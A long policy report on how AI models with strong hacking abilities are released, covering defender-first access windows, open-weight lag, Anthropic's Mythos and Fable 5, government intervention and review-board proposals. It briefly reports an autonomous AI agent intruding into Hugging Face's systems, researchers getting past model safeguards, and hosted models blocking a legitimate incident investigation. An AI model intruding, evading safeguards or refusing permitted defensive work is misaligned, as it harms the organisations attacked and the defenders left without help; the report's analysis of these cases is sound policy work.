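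A state agency may already have a model as good as the one being withheld. Withholding the model then does not reduce the agency's capability, but it may still deny defenders a useful tool. In that case, controlled access is justified only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage to outweigh the lost defence.

In a simplified version of the model, Commey also works out how fast attackers must find substitutes before open release becomes better than controlled access. Start with a world in which skilled attackers can never find one. Let θ be the net loss from release in that world, as a share of all the harm skilled attackers could do if they had the model from the first day. Release becomes better once λ_S exceeds

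ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ is one half, the threshold is 0.35, an average wait of nearly three years. If θ is three quarters, the threshold is 1.05, an average wait of about 11 months. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when opportunists would do a great deal of damage, no attacker speed is high enough to make release better. If θ is below zero, release is better however slow the attackers are.

### How well a defender-first window works

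Early access protects nobody until defenders have used the AI model to find weaknesses and put the fixes in place. In Commey's model, selected defenders finish this work at a rate μ. To benefit fully from a window of τ years, they must finish before skilled attackers find a substitute and the public release occurs.

At any time *t*, the probability density for finishing is μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have nothing is e^(−λ_S*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up from the start of the window to its end gives the chance of success:

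μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody wins it within the time limit.

At Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. With λ_S at 0.95 and a one-year window, the first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97, so the chance of success is about 0.70. If μ is only 0.5 and λ_S is 4, the same calculation gives about 0.11.

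| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months | 13 months | No end | 72% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | No end | 11% |

At the baseline, extending the window from one year to forever adds only about two percentage points. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure from 70% to 84%. A laboratory that wants early access to matter should therefore put more effort into helping recipients deploy fixes than into negotiating a longer delay. Commey suggests tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches, not only to a date.

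The formula describes a single typical defender. It leaves out faulty fixes, the possibility that a recipient leaks the model, and how many organisations are covered. If the recipients are ten large software companies, a hospital benefits only when it installs their updates. Even users who install updates promptly can be exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could work out an attack from a published fix before users had received the fix.

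### Which policy comes out best

Commey's full model adds opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wider access, the burden removable safeguards place on honest users, and irreversible damage. It also assumes that a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey capped the window at two years and the result is close to that cap, so the 1.72 years is not a recommendation.

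All of these inputs are assumptions. To see how much they matter, Commey varied 13 of them at once and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations, spread evenly over a chosen range for each input. Commey then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges. For example, attackers find substitutes at 0.3 to 3 times the defenders' rate in the main version, and at 0.15 to 4 times in the wide version.

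| Best policy | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access wins in 7.7% of the combinations and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. The share for controlled access more than quadruples between the narrow and wide versions, even though only the analyst's view of what is plausible changes. Safeguarded open weights have the largest share in all three versions. However, a policy that wins 43.6% of the combinations does not have a 43.6% chance of being right, because nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world.

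The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Commey divided each input's range into quarters and counted how often controlled access won in the lowest and highest quarters.

| Input | Controlled access wins, lowest quarter | Controlled access wins, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
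| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes matters, but less than the damage opportunists would do and the benefits of wider access. So a debate about whether foreign spies will get the capability anyway can leave out most of the problem.

Safeguarded open weights do well in Commey's analysis largely because of another assumption, that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse at the baseline and reduce the model's defensive value by 13%. Tests of real open models give reasons to doubt the 62% figure. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against hosted Claude models with safeguards. The researchers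 published this for Anthropic, which sells access to Claude and competes with Z.AI. Their test also left out the people who matter most for Commey's figure, those who would give up after one refusal.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model stops delaying people once they can run a comparable open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

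AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The second was a simulated company network in which a model had to complete 32 steps in sequence, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

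AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks. These networks also had no active defenders, so succeeding on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open models were cheaper too. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, although DeepSeek did not get as far. These figures are based on advertised prices and exclude an attacker's other expenses.

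Other researchers have found similar lags with other tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research based its estimate on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. For general AI capability, Epoch AI calculated an average lag for the first months of 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier top scores.

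| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

In July, AISI did not know whether open models would catch up with the unusually large advances that closed models had made that spring. By December, open models had largely kept pace. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi, an open model, matched Mythos, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi's weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", while the hacking ability available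 to anyone had increased.

### From a lag to a head start

Commey warns against using these lags as the attackers' waiting time in the formula, because the time between two release dates is not the time that a particular attacker needs. Some attackers may steal a model or get around a hosted model's safeguards long before an open one appears. Others may be unable to run the open model once it is released. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1 Pro, so many people who can download it, including small defenders, cannot run it on their own machines.

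An open release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's model does not allow for this, because it assumes the two groups find substitutes independently. If everyone were waiting for the same open model, neither group would gain an advantage from the wait. Skilled attackers would be ahead only if they had other means of access, such as theft, or adopted the new model faster.

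Suppose selected defenders get early access to a model, attackers have no other route, and an open substitute appears after a known lag of *L* years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before then is roughly 1 − e^(−μ*L*). With Commey's μ of 2.5, a lag of four months gives 57% and a lag of seven months gives 77%. If defenders take two years on average, the chances fall to 15% and 25%. These lags are therefore long enough for an organisation that updates its systems quickly, but not for one that replaces its equipment every few years.

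One prominent attempt to use such a head start began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In August, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at hacking. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with Anthropic's model. This shows that they used the time, but how much protection users gained depends on how many of those flaws the defenders had fixed on users' machines by August.

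What happened after August is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had published the weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month without obvious disaster, and Lambert expected existing trouble to accelerate rather than a new kind to emerge. In October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

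By August, defenders had already had months to prepare, partly because Anthropic withheld its model. A calm September is therefore poor evidence of what would have followed a release without that head start, since it could mean either that the danger was always exaggerated or that the delay worked.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes two opposing views of who benefits once an open model is released. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey's results support the importance of speed. When both groups receive the weights together but need time to put them to use, immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first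 window at the baseline only if defenders are faster.

### When hosted models refused to help a defender

Withholding weights can also hamper defenders who have hosted access. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company needed to reconstruct what the agent had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading hosted models. This meant submitting large amounts of the intruder's material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

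Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The staff used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job they said would usually take days. Running the model themselves also meant that none of the stolen passwords and keys in the records left the company.

The case shows that safeguards against misuse can stop legitimate work at a bad moment, and that an open-weight model can be a real help to a defender. It does not show how often this happens. Hugging Face did not name the providers or report how many requests they had blocked, and nobody compared several models on the same records. Hugging Face is also an unusual defender, because its business is hosting open models and it has the staff and computers to run a large one at short notice.

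The Hugging Face case also does not show that wider release would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised organisations to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

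Giving defenders access would not necessarily require publishing the weights of every powerful model. Commey suggests that a developer could supply a private copy to operators of critical infrastructure, or set up an emergency mode that lets identified investigators submit material the safeguards normally block. The developer would have to log this use and protect the accounts from theft, since the mode would also be valuable to an attacker.

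### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a release decision would need and that remain unmeasured:

1. How long skilled attackers take to obtain a good enough substitute by any route, including theft.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one legally, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to get from having a model to having tested protection in use.
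4. How many attackers become active only because a model is public and easy to use, and how much harm they do.
5. How much extra defensive work comes from wider access, and whether a given capability does more for attack or for protection.
6. How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

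Hosted providers could fairly easily count the requests from verified security teams that their safeguards block, and a developer that offers early access could ask recipients when each fix reached their users. It is much harder to observe how long attackers wait to get a model, because a group that has stolen one or built its own has good reason to keep quiet about it.

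## Who decides how powerful models are released today?

Usually the developer decides. A company that has trained a powerful model can publish the weights, sell hosted access or keep the model to itself, and no law in the United States or the European Union requires it to get approval first. But governments can intervene, as in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to share the decision with outsiders, but most remain proposals.

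### Publishing the weights

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its reasoning model R1 and published the weights the same day. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, chose a licence that permits almost any use, and said it wanted to support other researchers. As Commey points out, a US laboratory that withheld a similar model after that could expect to gain less time, because DeepSeek had already released a substitute.

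When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published the weights on the day of the announcement. It had postponed the release that summer to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. To imitate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The altered model stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk, so the company went ahead with the release. Outside experts commented on the method, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results.

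Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Attackers could use the hosted version from the first day, so defenders did not get access first. At most, Moonshot had eleven days to watch how people used the model while it could still decide to withhold the weights.

These decisions also affect a company's income. Meta argued that customers of its open Llama models could avoid depending on one supplier, and acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on them. In Commey's model, a laboratory chooses the release policy with the highest value of

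π − χ*J*

where π is its profit, *J* is the harm that follows from the release and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. Suppose that publishing the weights would earn a company an extra $50 million and cause $200 million of harm. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, it loses $20 million and gains $50 million, so it publishes. It would hold back only if it bore more than a quarter.

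A company can also be biased toward withholding a model. One that relies on subscription revenue may withhold a model that would have saved defenders far more than anyone else would have lost, because those savings do not appear in its accounts. Commey concludes that a laboratory's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society, whichever policy it prefers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not intend to make generally available because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, it found nearly all of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic described in detail.

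Anthropic gave three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

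Few outsiders could test these claims, because few had the model. The software developer Simon Willison checked one of them in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He found that OpenBSD had issued a matching fix on 25 March and that the code around it was indeed about 27 years old. He also quoted Anthropic's report that its earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

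Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could all use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

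Anthropic also had to decide how much to publish about the flaws. For many that had no fix yet, it posted a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal them after a patch. The Partnership on AI had suggested a similar approach for delayed papers.

### From 50 organisations to the public

Anthropic said it aimed to let everyone use models this strong once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model first. In the meantime, it gave more defenders access.

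| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Roughly 50 organisations receive Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
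| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |

Many of the new partners in June supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement also said that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

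One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still not reach the dangerous abilities.

Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Its own teams, the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, so the change of position may reflect real progress. But the standard on 2 June was "highly robust", and on 9 June, after the public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class, Anthropic alone judged that the safeguards were good enough.

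Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. Z.AI had one sooner, and published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The time available to Glasswing's partners therefore depended partly on a decision by a competitor in another country.

### What the defenders fixed

By the start of June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, an average of over 200 for each of the original organisations. Anthropic's June announcement does not give the number they had fixed. The three examples from April all had patches before Anthropic described them, but that is too small a sample to judge how many of the others have been fixed.

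Anthropic said finding flaws had become easy, but the obstacle was that people still had to confirm each one, report it to the right maintainer, write a patch and get users to install it. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, saying in spring 2026 that he spent hours every day on AI-assisted reports, many of them very good. Those reports were not necessarily from Mythos Preview, but a stronger model adds to the same workload.

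The original budget seems to have allowed too little for this problem. The free use of the model was worth up to 25 times as much as the cash for open-source security. Partners could use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, but a volunteer with a full inbox may need help from another maintainer more than another scan. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support towards disclosure and repair.

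In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects findings from AI, checks them and sends the most urgent ones to the people who can act on them. According to Commey, the announcement said work had begun but gave no repair times.

### Publicity and favoured access

Withholding a model can attract attention to it, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Willison called "too dangerous to release" a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was probably warranted this time. The patched flaws support that view, because software makers could check what Mythos Preview had found, whereas OpenAI had only forecasts of misuse in February 2019. The publicity also had political effects. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) linked Anthropic's announcement to the White House's decision to support some safety measures after initially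 resisting them.

The objection about favoured access is harder to answer. Anthropic chose the partners, several of which were among the world's richest companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. A rival software firm outside the programme had to wait while its competitors searched their own products with a better tool.

Beginning with large companies made sense because a flaw in Windows or Linux exposes far more people than a flaw in a small firm's program. But Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had invited about 200 organisations, at most roughly one in a thousand of that number.

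In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the larger security effort. By October, the company had opened applications to more security professionals. This is fairer than relying on invitations, but the applications still went to Anthropic rather than to an independent body.

### The US government intervenes

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

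The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write a demonstration attack for one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including an open-weight one, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. This is a marginal-risk argument, and it is strong if the tests were sound. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and was losing customers while the order lasted.

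Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. An earlier letter from the department, quoted by Fortune (2026), had cleared Mythos 5 only for "certain trusted partners".

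OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same month. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow US companies and help their Chinese rivals.

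Critics objected mainly to how the government had acted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that decisions about access were quietly moving from open politics into national security.

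The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The government had no comparable way to withdraw Kimi K3. As Commey notes, US chip controls may slow the training of later models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

### What official rules say about release

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that made government review voluntary. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners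 together with officials. The draft of the order had proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The executive order fits a release like Mythos Preview's, in which selected partners get access first. It doesn't explain how the 30 days apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights on the day it announces the model. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The legal site Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

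Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had finished the detailed framework by early August. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

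It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because a published test would help developers train for it and might reveal methods of attack, but secrecy about the procedure is much harder to defend. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer cannot prepare for a review if it does not know whether its model qualifies.

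*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. The case is hypothetical and the think tank opposes the administration, but nothing in the public rules would let an outsider detect such favoritism.

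The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing power. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, asks developers to manage the risk of misuse throughout a model's life, test for each type of danger separately and consider marginal risk. The guidance is voluntary and gives no one the power to stop a release. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose their safety procedures, but they also leave the release decision to the company.

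The European Union goes further but does not require approval before release. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to do this before release and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it reaches the market. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, and to hold back a model if they find its risks unacceptable under criteria that each company writes for itself.

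Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the company. The Act allows the European Commission to fine developers and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a hosted model across the EU, but it would not affect downloaded copies of an open model.

China regulates public AI services more than the release of model weights. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on content and data, and must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Research and internal use fall outside these rules, according to Commey, and the government has encouraged open-source development at home and abroad. A Chinese laboratory may therefore face closer scrutiny for offering a chatbot to the Chinese public than for releasing model weights for anyone to download.

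### Companies agreeing on common practices

In June 2022, the AI developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations for deploying language models. They advised companies to prohibit harmful uses and enforce the ban, for example by limiting requests, filtering content and approving applications before launch. They also advised companies to test their models for unintended harm, document known weaknesses and share what they learn about safety.

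The three companies' agreement showed that rivals can settle on common precautions. But all three sold hosted access, and the practices suited that business. For example, a developer cannot limit requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. The document also did not say which models a company should withhold or for how long, and it set no penalty for ignoring it.

Anthropic began a narrower joint project after the withdrawal of Fable 5. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, it started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

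1. How much it adds to what people can do with existing tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily others can find it.

Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on this scale's first point, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have given the government a reason to wait for a repair instead of ordering a withdrawal. But it would not have set a threshold for withdrawal, and the companies that drafted it would be scoring their own products.

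### Review boards

In May 2022, Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford proposed that the field develop community norms for releasing foundation models, with a review board to help apply them. They were responding to a confusing mix of policies. Some developers published everything, some offered only hosted access, and some shared nothing, often without clearly explaining why.

Under their plan, a developer would announce which models it could share and what research it considered most urgent. Researchers would then apply, stating their goals, the kind of access they needed (such as the weights or the training data) and how they would handle the risks. The board would review each application and make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision and release the material.

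For Mythos Preview, such a board could have recommended giving access to a university team or a hospital network that did no business with Anthropic. Everyone would have known how to apply, and Anthropic would have had to overrule a public body to exclude a critic. But the board would have dealt mainly with research access, and Anthropic would still have decided whether to release the model to the public and whether to accept the board's advice.

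In 2021, the Partnership on AI asked the field to consider an advisory board like the one in US biology. Such a board could address the wider question. It would need security experts who could confidentially examine a model and the unpatched vulnerabilities it has found. There would have been time to consult them about Mythos Preview, because many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

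A review board would have difficulty acting quickly enough. The biology board took more than three months to reverse its first advice on the bird flu papers, and open-weight models have lately trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking. A board that slow could use up most of the head start defenders have. It would have to meet within days, which requires paid members, secure computers and access to the model before the company has fixed a launch date.

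### Mandatory outside testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants lawmakers to give outsiders a formal role in release decisions. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares powerful models to aircraft, which need technical approval before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

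*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded the proposal in November. It kept mandatory outside testing and added evaluators who work inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. The power to block training would move the check from the finished model to an earlier stage, as biology did after the bird flu dispute. It would also address the danger of internal use, which release rules miss because a company can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it.

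Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded more favorably to Amodei's September essay, which called for slower development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed at the time that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry design its own supervision. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

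There is a conflict of interest, because a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a new one, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The Center for American Progress, which has no model to sell, also wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible veto by Congress. These checks are more specific than Amodei's call in June for protection against favouritism.

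### Comparing the options

| Who decides or advises | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | None | Immediate | Full, until it publishes the weights |
| Companies acting together | High | Low | Slow to agree, quick to apply | Pressure from peers |
| Stanford's proposed board | High on research | Moderate | Depends on its staff | None, because the developer decides |
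| A board like biology's | Broad | Fairly high | Three months for one reversal | None of its own |
| US officials, as in June 2026 | High on hacking | High from companies, low from politics | Hours to weeks | Strong over hosted US models |
| The EU's AI Office and Commission | Relies partly on developers' reports | High from companies | Mostly after release | Fines and withdrawal orders |
| Licensed outside testers and a regulator | Depends on access to the model | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Unknown | Strong over companies within reach |

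Developers have considerable advantages in speed and knowledge. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview without waiting for a law, and a regulator with no experience of such models might not have recognised the danger in time. But another company is just as free to release a similar model immediately.

Outside testers would help most with the facts, such as whether a model can attack a well-defended network or whether its safeguards hold. How much risk the public should accept is a political judgement that technical skill doesn't give testers the authority to make. That favours separating the two tasks, so that independent testers publish as much as they safely can and a public authority decides under rules a court can enforce. Amodei's proposal and the Center's both have roughly this structure, although one comes from a company and the other from a critic of the government.

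If developers could choose and pay private testers themselves, a tester known for strict results might lose business, just as an auditor of GPT-2 might have feared losing access. The regulator could avoid this by assigning testers itself and paying them from fees charged to all large developers.

A national regulator would still have little power over model weights released abroad. It could forbid domestic companies from hosting a dangerous model or building products with it, which would reduce casual use, but anyone with suitable computers could run a downloaded copy in private. The regulator would need the cooperation of the country where the developer works to delay the release itself.

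## Does AI need shared publication norms at all?

The best argument for shared norms is that when groups decide separately, one group's mistake is enough to make a dangerous result public, even if every group is careful. The most serious objections are that norms would give large companies more power, and that companies already cite safety to protect trade secrets. Both objections are well founded, but they apply mainly to norms that let a company withhold work without explaining why.

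### The case for shared norms

The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued for shared norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), while OpenAI was preparing to release the last version of GPT-2. She argued that markets and politics favour immediate, concrete benefits over risks that are distant and spread across many people. She therefore wanted the field to agree on principles before the next difficult case arose. A team that has spent a year on a model is unlikely to devise a fair standard for releasing it in the week before a deadline.

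Crootof's list of considerations extends beyond deliberate misuse to whether the harm would be permanent, whether the people affected would ever find out and be able to trace it to its source, and what society would lose if the work stayed unpublished. She did not expect everyone to comply, since "all norms enjoy only limited compliance", and some researchers ignore the norm of openness too. In her view, norms develop through argument, as laboratories give their reasons for withholding work, others criticise weak reasons, and the field's expectations become clearer. She reported that Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private to help establish such norms.

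The Partnership on AI bases its case on expertise, arguing that "no one knows more about AI research than AI researchers themselves". It adds that people in biosecurity widely accept some responsibility for the effects of their research. This is a good argument for researchers telling others what they know about a danger, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the public sees, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how much risk society should accept.

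The Partnership's other argument is about coordination. Its project page imagines a team that discovers a danger halfway through a project but whose funder requires it to publish everything, and a talented young researcher who joins a laboratory with no risk review because publishing freely is better for a career. In both cases, caution puts the people who practise it at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would be smaller if funders and employers all expected some caution.

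### The unilateralist's curse

Coordination can matter even if nobody gains from being careless. Suppose ten teams have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If *N* groups can each act alone and each makes the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is

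*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Teams able to publish | Chance that at least one does, if *p* is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

In their model, each group's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, so the groups are not biased towards publishing, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is the most likely to have overestimated the item's value.

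Bostrom and his co-authors give the hydrogen bomb as one historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors leave open whether this did more harm than good. The example shows only that a fifth party could publish the secret even though all four governments had chosen to keep it.

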